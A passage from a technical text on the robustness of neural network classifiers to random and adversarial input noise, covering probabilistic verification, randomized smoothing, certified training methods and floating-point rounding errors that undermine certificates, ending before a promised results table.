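Suppose the XOR network receives the input (1, 0), and each coordinate has independent noise, uniform between −0.3 and 0.3. The class changes when the two noise values add up to more than 0.5 or less than −0.5. In the worst case they add up to 0.6, so the classification is not robust at ε = 0.3.

All possible pairs of errors form a square with sides of 0.6 and an area of 0.36. The pairs that change the class form two small triangles at opposite corners, each with an area of 0.1 × 0.1/2 = 0.005. The failure probability is therefore 0.01/0.36 = 1/36, or about 2.8%. For any ε of at least 0.25, the same calculation gives a failure probability of (1 − 1/(4ε))², which is 0.15% at ε = 0.26 and 25% at ε = 0.5.

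At (0, 0) and (1, 1), only one corner of the box changes the class, so the failure probability at ε = 0.3 is 1.4%. These inputs have the same true robust radius as (1, 0) but fail half as often.

Correlation between the input errors also matters. If both inputs at (1, 0) always have the same error, the class changes whenever that error exceeds 0.25 in size, which happens in 16.7% of draws. If the errors are always opposite, they cancel and the class never changes. Worst-case analysis of the full box gives the same result for all these kinds of noise.

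### Noise that can leave the box

Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, has no maximum size, so no finite box contains all of it. A certificate can still limit the failure probability. Inside the certified box the class never changes, so a failure requires noise outside it:

probability of failure ≤ probability that the noise leaves the box.

Suppose each coordinate of the input (1, 0) has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. IBP certifies the classification for noise of up to 1/12 in each coordinate. The noise exceeds this in at least one coordinate about 65% of the time, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability. Using the true robust radius of 1/4 lowers the bound to 2.5%. The actual failure probability is only 0.04%, because most noise that exceeds this radius doesn't change the classification. With a standard deviation of 0.03, IBP's bound falls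 to 1.1%.

An interval bound gives a weaker guarantee against random noise as the number of inputs grows, because one large error is enough to put the noisy input outside the box that the bound covers. With independent Gaussian noise on 784 pixels, this happens in 88% of draws if the box extends three standard deviations in each direction. The rate drops to 4.8% at four standard deviations and 0.045% at five.

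The certified region can be an ellipsoid instead of a box. In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) start with an ellipsoid that contains the noisy input with a stated probability and compute an ellipsoid for the output. They need only the mean and covariance of the noise.

### How random errors cancel in high dimensions

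A linear classifier shows the effect of dimension. Suppose it has a margin of m, and each of its d inputs has a weight of 1 or −1 in that margin. In the worst case, errors of size ε in every input reduce the margin by dε, so the true robust radius is m/d.

Independent random errors partly cancel. If each of the d errors has mean zero and standard deviation σ, their variances add up to dσ², so the margin typically shifts by about σ√d. This shift equals the margin m when σ = m/√d, which is √d times the worst-case radius, or 28 times for d = 784.

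For example, with a margin of m = 7.84, the worst-case radius is 0.01, while Gaussian noise must have a standard deviation of 0.28 for its typical shift to equal the margin. Even then, the class changes in only 16% of draws. Interval arithmetic is exact for this classifier, so none of the difference comes from loose bounds.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove a similar result for changes measured by straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm). They consider how far an input must move in a random direction before its class changes. For linear classifiers, this distance is typically about √d times the shortest distance to a class change in any direction. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundaries between classes are not too curved.

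They also study an attacker who can choose the worst change within a random subspace of k dimensions. The factor then falls to √(d/k), so control over 1% of the dimensions reduces it to 10. On four image networks, with k between d/100 and d/4, the measured distances were on average at most 10% above this prediction. A network can therefore tolerate a lot of random noise and still be vulnerable to noise that is only slightly adversarial.

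The factor of 28 also depends on the weights. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) show in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that, for uniform noise in a box, the factor is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. This ratio is √d for equal weights, about 22 for typical random weights with d = 784, and 1 if the classifier uses a single pixel. The factor also depends on the noise being independent across pixels. If all the weights are 1 and a calibration error shifts every pixel by the same amount, the shifts don't cancel, and a shift of 0.01 again uses up the margin of 7.84.

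### Measuring the effect by sampling

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability is to draw noise many times and count how often the class changes. For the XOR network at (1, 0), 10,000 draws with ε = 0.3 would produce about 278 failures, giving an estimate of the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. If none of N draws fails, the failure probability is below about 3/N with 95% confidence.

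Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, use sampling to measure how noise affects the error over a whole data set. They treat the network as a black box, so they need only its outputs. For noise level σ, their measure is the smallest θ for which

P(mean squared error ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α.

With α set to 0.05, the mean squared error stays at or below θ in at least 95% of noise draws. A smaller θ means a more robust network. For classifiers, the Brier score replaces the mean squared error. It measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct answer and runs from 0 to 1.

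The noise is Gaussian, and its standard deviation is σ times that of the feature. Levene and Harris raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on five data sets and left categorical features unchanged. They also added noise to only a quarter, half or three quarters of the numeric values. A robustness curve plots θ, divided by the error without noise, against σ. On all five data sets, the curves closely fitted a Gompertz function, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off.

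From the fitted curves they also computed a robustness index, in which 1 is best. These are the results when every numeric value receives noise:

| Data set | σ at which θ is twice the error without noise | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| US cancer deaths by year | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | above 1 | 0.28 |
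| MNIST digits | 0.153 | 0.17 |

The two columns give very different rankings. The network for cancer deaths has the best index, although its θ doubles at the smallest noise level. Its fitted curve puts θ at about 94 times the original error at σ = 1, while for heart disease θ does not quite double. The index does not reflect the size of this increase because it first rescales every curve to run from 0 to 1. It compares only how early the curves rise towards their own maximum.

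Dividing by the original error can mislead too, because it makes networks that were already inaccurate look more robust. If noise doubled the digit classifier's Brier score, the score would be only 0.027, about a quarter of the heart-disease network's score without noise. The results for the cancer-death and flu-vaccination networks are also weak evidence, since each network had only 31 data points and Levene and Harris tested it on its training data.

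The measure bounds the mean squared error with high probability, not in the worst case, and the bound is approximate because it relies on sampling. The error can exceed θ by any amount in up to 5% of draws. An average over a data set can also hide an input whose class changes easily, and the Brier score can rise without any class changing.

Plain sampling needs about a billion draws, on average, to produce one failure that has a probability of one in a billion. For such rare failures, Webb and colleagues instead use multi-level splitting, which reaches the failure through a series of more common events.

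1. Draw random noise and keep, say, the tenth of the draws that leave the smallest margin.
2. Copy these draws and move the copies at random, rejecting any move that raises the margin above the level just reached.
3. Keep the tenth with the smallest margin again, and repeat until the margin reaches zero.

Each round multiplies the estimate by 1/10, so estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about nine rounds. If the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, the method stops and reports zero, which is a statistical estimate, not a proof. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter decided against this technique for their own work because it seemed to lack formal guarantees.

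### Proving a limit on the failure probability

Probabilistic verification bounds the failure probability with certainty for a stated noise distribution. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses a linear relaxation to get a lower bound on the margin that is a linear function of the inputs. The probability that this function is positive is at most the probability that the class stays the same, and it is much easier to calculate.

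For the XOR network at (0, 0) with ε = 0.3, the relaxation gives a lower bound of 0.4 − (x₁ + x₂) on the margin. With uniform noise, this bound is negative in 5.6% of draws, so the failure probability is at most 5.6%. The true value is 1.4%. At (1, 0), the lower bound is the constant 1 − 4ε = −0.2. Because it is negative for every draw, the method cannot prove that the failure probability is below 100%, although the network fails in only 2.8% of draws.

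When the class was allowed to change in 0.01% of draws, *PROVEN* certified larger radii than the worst-case method, by up to 78.9% for small MNIST and CIFAR networks and up to 32.8% for large ones. These gains are small compared with the factor of √d for typical noise. Part of the difference comes from requiring such a low failure rate. Much of the rest probably comes from the linear bounds, which loosen as the box grows.

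Splitting the box can give both a lower and an upper bound on the failure probability. If we cut the box around (1, 0) with ε = 0.3 into 3,600 equal squares and run IBP on each, it proves that the class is "different" throughout 3,443 squares and "same" throughout 57, leaving 100 undecided. With uniform noise, the failure probability is therefore between 1.6% (57/3,600) and 4.4% (157/3,600).

An even grid is impractical when a network has many inputs. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use samples to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, then divide the input space with regression trees. They refine the pieces in order of probability and obtain a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output.

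### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses random noise to obtain a guarantee against deliberate changes, but the guarantee applies to a new classifier. To classify an input, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to it, runs the original network on the result, and returns the class that is most probable over all such noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that if the original network returns this class with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

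R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard bell curve lies. The proof considers the least favourable network with this p, whose class boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to the attacker's change and at a distance R from the input. The attacker must move the input to that surface to lower the class's probability to one half.

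At (1, 0) with σ = 0.25, the XOR network outputs "different" in 84.3% of noisy draws, so R is about 0.25. With σ = 0.6, it outputs "different" in only 44.4% of draws. No other input gives a higher share at this noise level, so the smoothed classifier outputs "same" everywhere, which makes it perfectly robust but wrong on two of the four inputs.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p. If that limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. Otherwise, it certifies a radius, with at most a 0.1% chance that the radius is too large. This uncertainty comes from the sampling, and a correct certificate covers every change within the radius.

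The method works with any network because it needs only the predicted classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, its certified accuracy was 49% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and each image took 110 seconds to certify. This radius is not comparable with the ε of a perturbation box. If all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image change equally, a radius of 0.5 lets each change by only a third of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

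*LipNeXt* (2026) argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that reducing it takes many more samples. But when every noisy copy gets the same class, lowering the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius. The thousands of network runs per image are a more serious obstacle.

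### Sensor noise or a deliberate attacker

An interval certificate is appropriate when an attacker can choose any noise in the box, when a sensor's maximum error is known but its distribution is not, or when calibration errors affect many inputs together. Randomized smoothing is appropriate when the attacker's noise has a limited ℓ2 norm and the smoothed classifier is the one in use. Zhao (2025) points out in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that smoothing draws random noise to certify a safe radius, not to measure a failure probability.

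For sensor noise with a known distribution, the failure probability is usually more useful than a worst-case bound. Zhao links worst-case robustness to security, and failure probabilities to safety and reliability. For safety and reliability, the risk has to be acceptably low but not zero. The acceptable level depends on how often the system makes a decision. If a camera classifies 30 images per second and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failure, it will fail about once every nine hours on average.

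A low failure probability gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. At (1, 0) with ε = 0.3, an attacker who adds uniform random noise and checks the output needs 36 attempts on average to change the class, compared with one attempt for an attacker who knows the weights.

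## Training networks whose interval bounds are tight

IBP certifies few or no decisions for most conventionally trained networks. Yet networks of the same design but with different weights can have interval bounds tight enough for IBP to certify more than 90% of the MNIST test images with noise of 0.3 per pixel. Certified training finds such weights by including the interval bounds in the loss it minimises.

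### The interval loss

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss. With two classes and a margin of m, this loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which shrinks as the margin grows. Gowal and colleagues add a second term:

total loss = κ × loss on the actual scores + (1 − κ) × loss on the worst-case scores

The worst-case scores are the correct class's lower bound and every other class's upper bound. κ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The second term, the interval loss, is never smaller than the loss at any input in the box. It consists of sums, products, absolute values and maxima, so training can compute how it changes with each weight, as it does for the ordinary loss.

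A second XOR network shows what this term adds. It also has two ReLU units:

g₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

g₂ = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂)

score of "different" = 1 − g₁ − g₂

score of "same" = g₁ + g₂

Wherever x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, these scores equal those of the original network, and the true robust radius is again 1/4 at all four 0/1 inputs. IBP now certifies the full 1/4 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), because only one unit is on there and nothing has to cancel. At (1, 0) and (0, 1), both units have the range [0, 2ε], so the score of "different" is at least 1 − 4ε and the certified radius is 1/8. The original network's certified radius was 1/12 at three of the four inputs.

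With ε = 0.1, the average losses over the four inputs are:

| | Original network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| True worst-case loss | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| Interval loss | 0.708 | 0.518 |

Only the interval loss favours the network with tighter bounds. Ordinary training favours neither network, and neither does training on attacks, even if every attack finds the worst input in the box.

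The interval loss takes little extra computation. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training images took Gowal and colleagues 1.5 seconds with ordinary training and 3.5 seconds with IBP. Training on seven-step PGD attacks took 8.5 seconds, and training on a linear relaxation developed by Eric Wong and colleagues took two minutes.

### Why training starts with ε at zero

The interval bounds of an untrained network are usually far too wide to be useful. In a random network with five layers of 100 units, noise of 0.4 typically grows to an interval radius of more than 2,000. The easiest way to reduce a training loss that penalizes wide intervals is to make the network ignore its input, since a constant output has an interval of zero width.

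When Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks with ε = 0.4 from the start, none exceeded 11.35% accuracy. The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so the best of these networks probably answered "1" for every image.

Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary training, then gradually raise ε from zero while lowering κ from 1 to either 0.5 or 0, whichever works better. ε rises over 10,000 of the 60,000 training steps on MNIST and 50,000 of the 100,000 on CIFAR-10. The final training ε can also exceed the test ε. For example, they trained their best MNIST network for testing at ε = 0.3 with ε = 0.4.

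### How tight the bounds became

Gowal and colleagues tested how tight the bounds were by computing each trained network's verified error rate twice, first with IBP alone and then with an exact solver. If the IBP bounds were loose, the solver would prove many more images stable and the second rate would be much lower. SVHN in the table is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and ε | Verified error, IBP | Verified error, exact solver | Error without noise | Same, after ordinary training |
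|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.92% | 2.23% | 1.06% | 0.65% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8.21% | 8.05% | 1.66% | 0.65% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 29.84% | 16.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 50.51% | 16.66% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 39.35% | 37.60% | 14.82% | 5.13% |

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the solver proved only 48 more of the 10,000 test images stable than IBP did. With ε = 2/255 it proved 590 more, perhaps because training with a smaller ε does less to tighten the network's bounds. The true gaps may be larger, since images that the solver left unresolved count as errors.

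The last two columns show the loss in accuracy. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network's error on unaltered images is three times as high as after ordinary training. The first-layer weights of the IBP-trained networks were mostly close to zero, and Gowal and colleagues took this as a sign that the method strongly limits what a network can represent. Larger networks partly compensate for this. At the same ε, the verified error fell from 72.93% for their smallest network to 67.96% for their largest.

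Interval bound propagation (IBP) has also been used to train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with all 1,000 classes. At ε = 1/255, IBP certified 6.13% of the images (a verified error rate of 93.87%), compared with 0.1% for a network that always gives the same answer. The result shows that IBP can train large networks, but this one misclassified 84.04% of the images even without noise, compared with 48.84% after ordinary training.

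### Making training more stable

Even with a gradual rise in ε, training on interval bounds could fail or depend heavily on its settings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, blamed the very loose bounds at the start. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses IBP for the ranges of the hidden units and a linear relaxation for the final margin. It then mixes two lower bounds on the margin:

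β × CROWN-IBP bound + (1 − β) × IBP bound

Usually β falls from 1 to 0 during training, so training relies mainly on the tighter linear bound early on and on the IBP bound later. The mixture is sound because a weighted average of two lower bounds is also a lower bound. For the original XOR network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.1, the IBP bound is −0.2 and the linear bound is 0.6. Setting β = 0.5 gives 0.2, which is below the true minimum of 0.6.

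On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP lowered the verified error rate from 55.88% to 46.03%. Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout for this result. At ε = 8/255 the rate was 66.94%, only slightly better than with IBP. The drawback is that the linear step takes about as much computation as one forward pass per class. According to Kaulen and colleagues, a 2020 refinement called loss fusion reduces this computation by bounding the loss directly instead of each score difference.

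In 2021, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues dealt with the same instability by choosing smaller initial weights, which stop the interval radii from exploding from layer to layer and keep the early loss manageable. They also placed batch normalisation before every ReLU to reduce an imbalance between active and inactive units. While ε is rising, two penalties discourage wide bounds and this imbalance.

These changes made much shorter training schedules possible. Gowal and colleagues went through the CIFAR-10 training images 3,200 times, though with large batches, while Kaulen and colleagues now use 160 or 260 passes. At 8/255, Shi's IBP-trained network reached a certified accuracy of 34.97%, compared with 32.04% in 2018. Later methods for ReLU networks have improved on this by less than one percentage point.

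### Mixing interval bounds with attacks

The interval loss also penalises a network for outputs it can never produce, because the bounds include them. Training to reduce this penalty may lower the network's accuracy without improving its real robustness. Several recent methods therefore use attacks to bring the training loss closer to the true worst-case loss.

SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs IBP on a small box around an attack point instead of on the whole perturbation box.

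1. Run PGD to find an input in the perturbation box with a high loss.
2. Place a box of radius λε around that input, where λ is between 0 and 1, and shift it if necessary so that it stays inside the perturbation box.
3. Compute the interval loss on the small box only.

For the original XOR network at (1, 1) with ε = 0.1, PGD moves both inputs down to 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the small box is centred at (0.92, 0.92) and has a radius of 0.02. IBP gives a lower bound on the margin of 0.44 on this box, compared with −0.2 on the full box. The true minimum is 0.6 on both, so the slack falls from 0.8 to 0.16, in proportion to λ.

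MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, mixes the two losses directly:

α × interval loss + (1 − α) × loss at the attack point

The attack loss is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and the interval loss is an upper bound, so a suitable α can bring their mixture close to the true value. TAPS, another method from 2023, instead splits the network in two and runs IBP through the first part and an attack on the second.

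The gains were large for small ε. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, Shi's IBP network had a clean accuracy (accuracy without noise) of 66.84% and a certified accuracy of 52.85%. SABR reached 79.24% and 62.84%, and MTL-IBP reached 80.11% and 63.24%. At ε = 8/255, MTL-IBP improved clean accuracy from 48.94% to 53.35% but certified accuracy by only half a percentage point.

### Unsound losses and sound certificates

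The losses of SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP are unsound, because they can be lower than the true worst-case loss when the attack misses the worst perturbation. At (0, 0) in the original XOR network with ε = 0.3, PGD started at the original input does not move, so the attack loss equals the ordinary loss, 0.313. The interval loss is 0.798, which here equals the true worst-case loss. With α = 0.5, MTL-IBP's loss is 0.556. This is below ln 2 (about 0.693), the loss when the two scores are equal, so the decision appears stable, but the class changes at (0.3, 0.3). SABR with λ = 0.2 would examine only a box of radius 0.06 around (0, 0) and find a margin of at least 0.76.

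The total loss of Gowal and colleagues is not an upper bound either when κ is above 0. With κ = 0.5, it is also 0.556 in this example. Its interval term is sound, as is CROWN-IBP's.

Certification remains sound even when the training loss is unsound, because the verifier bounds the trained network's scores over the whole perturbation box without using the loss. An unsound loss can still produce a network with poor certified accuracy.

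However, it can make verification slower. In Kaulen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, complete verification took an average of 47 seconds per image for networks trained with MTL-IBP and 52 seconds for SABR, compared with 7 seconds for plain IBP. When they retrained a network with SABR's published settings, they could certify only 46.29% of the images with a fast linear relaxation, whereas Müller and colleagues had reported 62.84% with a complete verifier.

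### Learning from a network trained on attacks

AD-CERT (Melis et al., 2026) keeps the interval loss but replaces the attack loss with a distillation loss, which trains the new network (the student) to match the outputs of a network already trained on attacks (the teacher). In each step, PGD perturbs an image to attack the student. Training then moves the student's class probabilities on the attacked image towards the teacher's probabilities on the original image.

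The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target for the differences between its class scores. The ordinary attack loss always falls further as the margin grows, so training with it keeps pushing the scores apart. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another class 0.05, the best difference between the student's scores for those classes is ln(0.9/0.05), or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes training smoother, although they did not test this explanation separately.

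A student network has to be trained with attacked images to match its teacher's accuracy under attack. When Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 student to copy its teacher on clean images only, without an interval loss, its accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. When they used attacked images, the student's accuracy was 73.62%.

In an experiment on TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, lowering the weight of the interval loss from 0.05 raised clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the weight became too small. A small amount of interval loss is therefore enough to make the network verifiable, and more of it can reduce both certified and clean accuracy.

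With the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT certified 27.68% of the TinyImageNet images, while CC-DIST, which copies the teacher's internal features, certified 23.57%. The advantage may be smaller when each method has its own best settings. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT beat CC-DIST by 5.40 percentage points in the shared setup, but beat CC-DIST's published result by only 0.48 points.

### Comparing methods at more than one setting

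Every method has a setting, such as κ, λ or α, that trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A paper that reports only one setting can make its method look better or worse than another depending on which one it chooses, and the amount of tuning also affects the comparison. CTBench, a code library and benchmark that Mao, Balauca and Vechev published in 2025, addressed this by implementing the methods in the same way and searching their settings systematically. It raised the certified accuracy of plain IBP at 2/255 from 52.85% to 55.99%. But it still chose one result per method, often favouring certified accuracy over clean accuracy.

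Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results for which neither clean nor certified accuracy can improve without lowering the other. For each method and benchmark, they used an automatic search to train 300 networks and scored them with fast, incomplete verifiers. They then checked a selection of the best networks with a complete verifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The next table gives clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second, in per cent. The tuned results are examples from the fronts.

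| Dataset and ε | IBP, CTBench | IBP, tuned by Kaulen | MTL-IBP, CTBench | MTL-IBP, tuned by Kaulen | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.52 / 94.00 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 98.66 / 93.73 | 98.85 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 79.21 / 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 53.69 / 35.84 |
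| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

Older methods had often received too little tuning. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP improved from CTBench's 67.60% clean and 57.11% certified accuracy to 76.33% and 60.94%. One reason is that later studies had dropped the gradual shift from ordinary to interval loss, and the search found that this shift matters for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. SABR also improved, from 77.86% and 63.61% to 80.15% and 64.44%.

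No method was best in every setting. For the smaller values of ε, SABR generally had the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. At ε = 8/255, the combined front included networks from all four methods. The tuned IBP and MTL-IBP networks in the table differ by 0.08 points in certified accuracy at this ε, but MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is about three points higher.

The table also weakens the claim that AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks. Melis and colleagues took most of their comparison figures from CTBench. On TinyImageNet, the tuned MTL-IBP network's certified accuracy is 2.48 points higher than AD-CERT's, at nearly the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, AD-CERT leads by about half a point, which may be due to chance, because Kaulen and colleagues found that training the same configuration from different random starts produced standard deviations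 of up to half a point.

All these figures are probably too high as estimates for new images, because researchers commonly choose settings by their results on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues also did this, to keep their results comparable, but then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The resulting fronts were worse than the original ones for all four methods at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255. Some of the drop could come from training on fewer images, if the final networks did not use the set-aside fifth.

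### Why looser bounds can train better networks

In 2018, training with the looser bounds of IBP gave lower verified error at larger values of ε than training with a tighter linear relaxation, even though a tighter bound is closer to the true worst-case loss. Gowal and colleagues trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 with IBP and with Wong's linear relaxation, and checked both with the exact solver. The verified error rate was 8.05% for IBP and 26.92% for the linear relaxation.

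In 2021, Nikola Jovanović and colleagues attributed this paradox to tighter relaxations making the loss discontinuous and harder to minimise, according to a summary by Melis and colleagues. DeepPoly's rule for the lower slope of a ReLU can cause a jump in the bounds. If a unit's sum has the range [−0.3, 0.3], the rule sets the slope to 0, and the lower bound on the unit's output is 0. If a training step then raises the bias very slightly, the slope switches to 1, and the lower bound drops to about −0.3. The gradient before the step does not reflect this drop. IBP's lower bound stays at 0, and in general its bounds change continuously with the weights.

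Zhang and colleagues conjectured a different explanation, that linear relaxations force the weights to be too small. Their evidence comes from one small MNIST network, which they trained while raising ε from 0 to 0.3. With Wong's method, the weights of the second layer did not grow, and they began to shrink at about ε = 0.2, when the verified error also started to climb. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the error rose little.

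Another explanation is how tight the trained network's interval bounds are. In the 2023 analysis by Mao, Müller and colleagues, only training methods that used IBP made these bounds much tighter. The XOR networks suggest why. The linear relaxation is exact for both of them at ε = 0.1, so a loss based on it is 0.437 for each and does not favor either. The interval loss is lower for the second network, so minimizing it favors weights that give less slack. But training on the interval loss also limits the functions the network can represent. Mao and colleagues found that pushing too hard for tight bounds worsens the balance between clean and certified accuracy, which fits the success of SABR and MTL-IBP.

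Looser bounds do not give better results at every ε. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Wong's published verified error rate of 46.11% was lower than IBP's 49.98%, and CROWN-IBP still beats IBP after careful tuning. The search by Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP should keep much of the linear bound until the end of training at 2/255 but almost none of it at 8/255. The interval loss seems easier to minimise when the box is large, and a tighter bound helps when the box is small.

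### How training affects an interval score

An interval score depends on how a network was trained as well as how stable its decisions are. The two XOR networks have the same true radius at (1, 0), but the second would get a better IBP score.

Changing the verifier can have a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP and computed its verified error rate at ε = 0.3 by two methods. IBP gave 10.68%, while CROWN, a linear relaxation that is usually much tighter, gave 65.26%. CROWN can do worse because the lower line of a linear relaxation can allow a ReLU unit to go below zero, which IBP never does. A network trained on one kind of bound may be easy to verify only with that kind, so Gowal and colleagues used an exact solver for their comparisons. When exact solving takes too long, one can run several sound methods and count an image as certified if any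 of them succeeds.

A sound certificate remains valid when a network is trained to improve it. If training raises the network's certified radius to 0.1, its true radius is at least 0.1, whether the improvement came from more stable decisions or tighter bounds. Other measures often become less reliable when networks are trained on them. For example, some networks resist only the attack used to train them.

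Training on intervals also makes a failed check more likely to mean that noise can change the network's answer. On CIFAR-10, with noise of up to 8/255 per pixel, the IBP-trained network of Gowal and colleagues classified 4,949 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and IBP failed to certify 1,793 of these. A PGD attack found noise that changed the class of 1,472 of the uncertified images, so at least 82% of the failures were due to real instability.

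## What a certificate leaves out: rounding, other perturbations and large models

An interval certificate proves that a network's mathematical formula assigns the same class to every input in a box. The program that runs the network rounds its results, so it computes a slightly different function, which the proof may not cover. Changes that matter in use, such as a tilted camera or a reworded sentence, may also fall outside a small box.

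### Rounding and the order of addition

Most neural network software stores numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps about seven significant decimal digits. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number the format can hold. The final error depends on the order of the operations. With three significant digits, for example,

(100 + 0.4) − 100 = 100 − 100 = 0

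(100 − 100) + 0.4 = 0.4

because 100.4 rounds to 100. Software libraries choose whichever order is fastest on the hardware. According to *TAO* (2025), differences in summation order, the merging of several operations into one and changes in scheduling can all make a deployed network's results vary.

For a unit that adds 1,024 products, the worst-case rounding error is about 1,024 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of the products' absolute values. If that sum is 100, the error can reach 0.006, though it is usually far smaller because the individual errors partly cancel. A certified margin of 0.5 is normally large enough to cover this error, but a margin of 0.000001 may not be.

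Rounding can also change the classification despite a large margin if the network contains huge numbers. Suppose one layer of the XOR network adds 2⁵⁴ to the score of "different", the next subtracts it, and the score of "same" is 1 minus the result. In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, so IBP still certifies the input (1, 0) up to 1/12. But even in the more precise 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 2⁵⁴ are 4 apart, so adding a score between 0 and 1 to 2⁵⁴ rounds to 2⁵⁴. The subtraction then leaves 0, and the program outputs "same" at all four 0/1 inputs.

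### Outward rounding

A verifier's own arithmetic introduces rounding errors. The standard remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The computed range then always contains the exact one, so the proof holds for the network's exact formula. In *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) give the example of e, which becomes [2.718281828, 2.718281829] at ten digits.

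The verifier can also cover the network's rounding by following the network's operations in the same order and at the same precision. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the network's rounded result stays between the rounded ends of the range. In the three-digit example, 100 + 0.4 becomes [100, 101], and subtracting 100 gives [0, 1], which contains both 0 and 0.4. If the verifier subtracts first, it gets exactly 0.4 and misses the 0 that a network gets by adding first. The certificate is therefore sound only for a stated order and precision.

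For the XOR network with 2⁵⁴, the score of "different" at (1, 0) has the range [0, 4] under outward rounding, even without noise, so the proof correctly fails. The centre-and-radius form of IBP needs an extra allowance for rounding because it doesn't pass the interval's two ends through the network's own operations.

Zhou and colleagues used outward rounding to check other tools' calculations of a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. For a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the correct value was 0.3227. Three tools that were sound in theory but used ordinary floating-point arithmetic returned 0.0411, which is 87% too low. The test was deliberately hard, with a box of radius 10⁻⁷ around a point where both hidden units switch. On a small digit classifier, away from such a point, the same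 tools were wrong by less than one part in ten million.

### Certificates that failed on real computers

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that an attacker can exploit errors this small. They left the network unchanged and searched for images that MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, wrongly certified as robust.

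1. Take an image that the verifier certifies and darken it until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Use the verifier to find the point in the perturbation box with the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Change small patches of that point at random, by about 10⁻⁷ per pixel, and keep the changes that lower the margin the program actually computes.

The experiment tested 32 images each from MNIST (ε = 0.1) and CIFAR-10 (ε = 2/255) on five versions of the convolution software. The table gives the number of images for which a class change was found inside a certified box.

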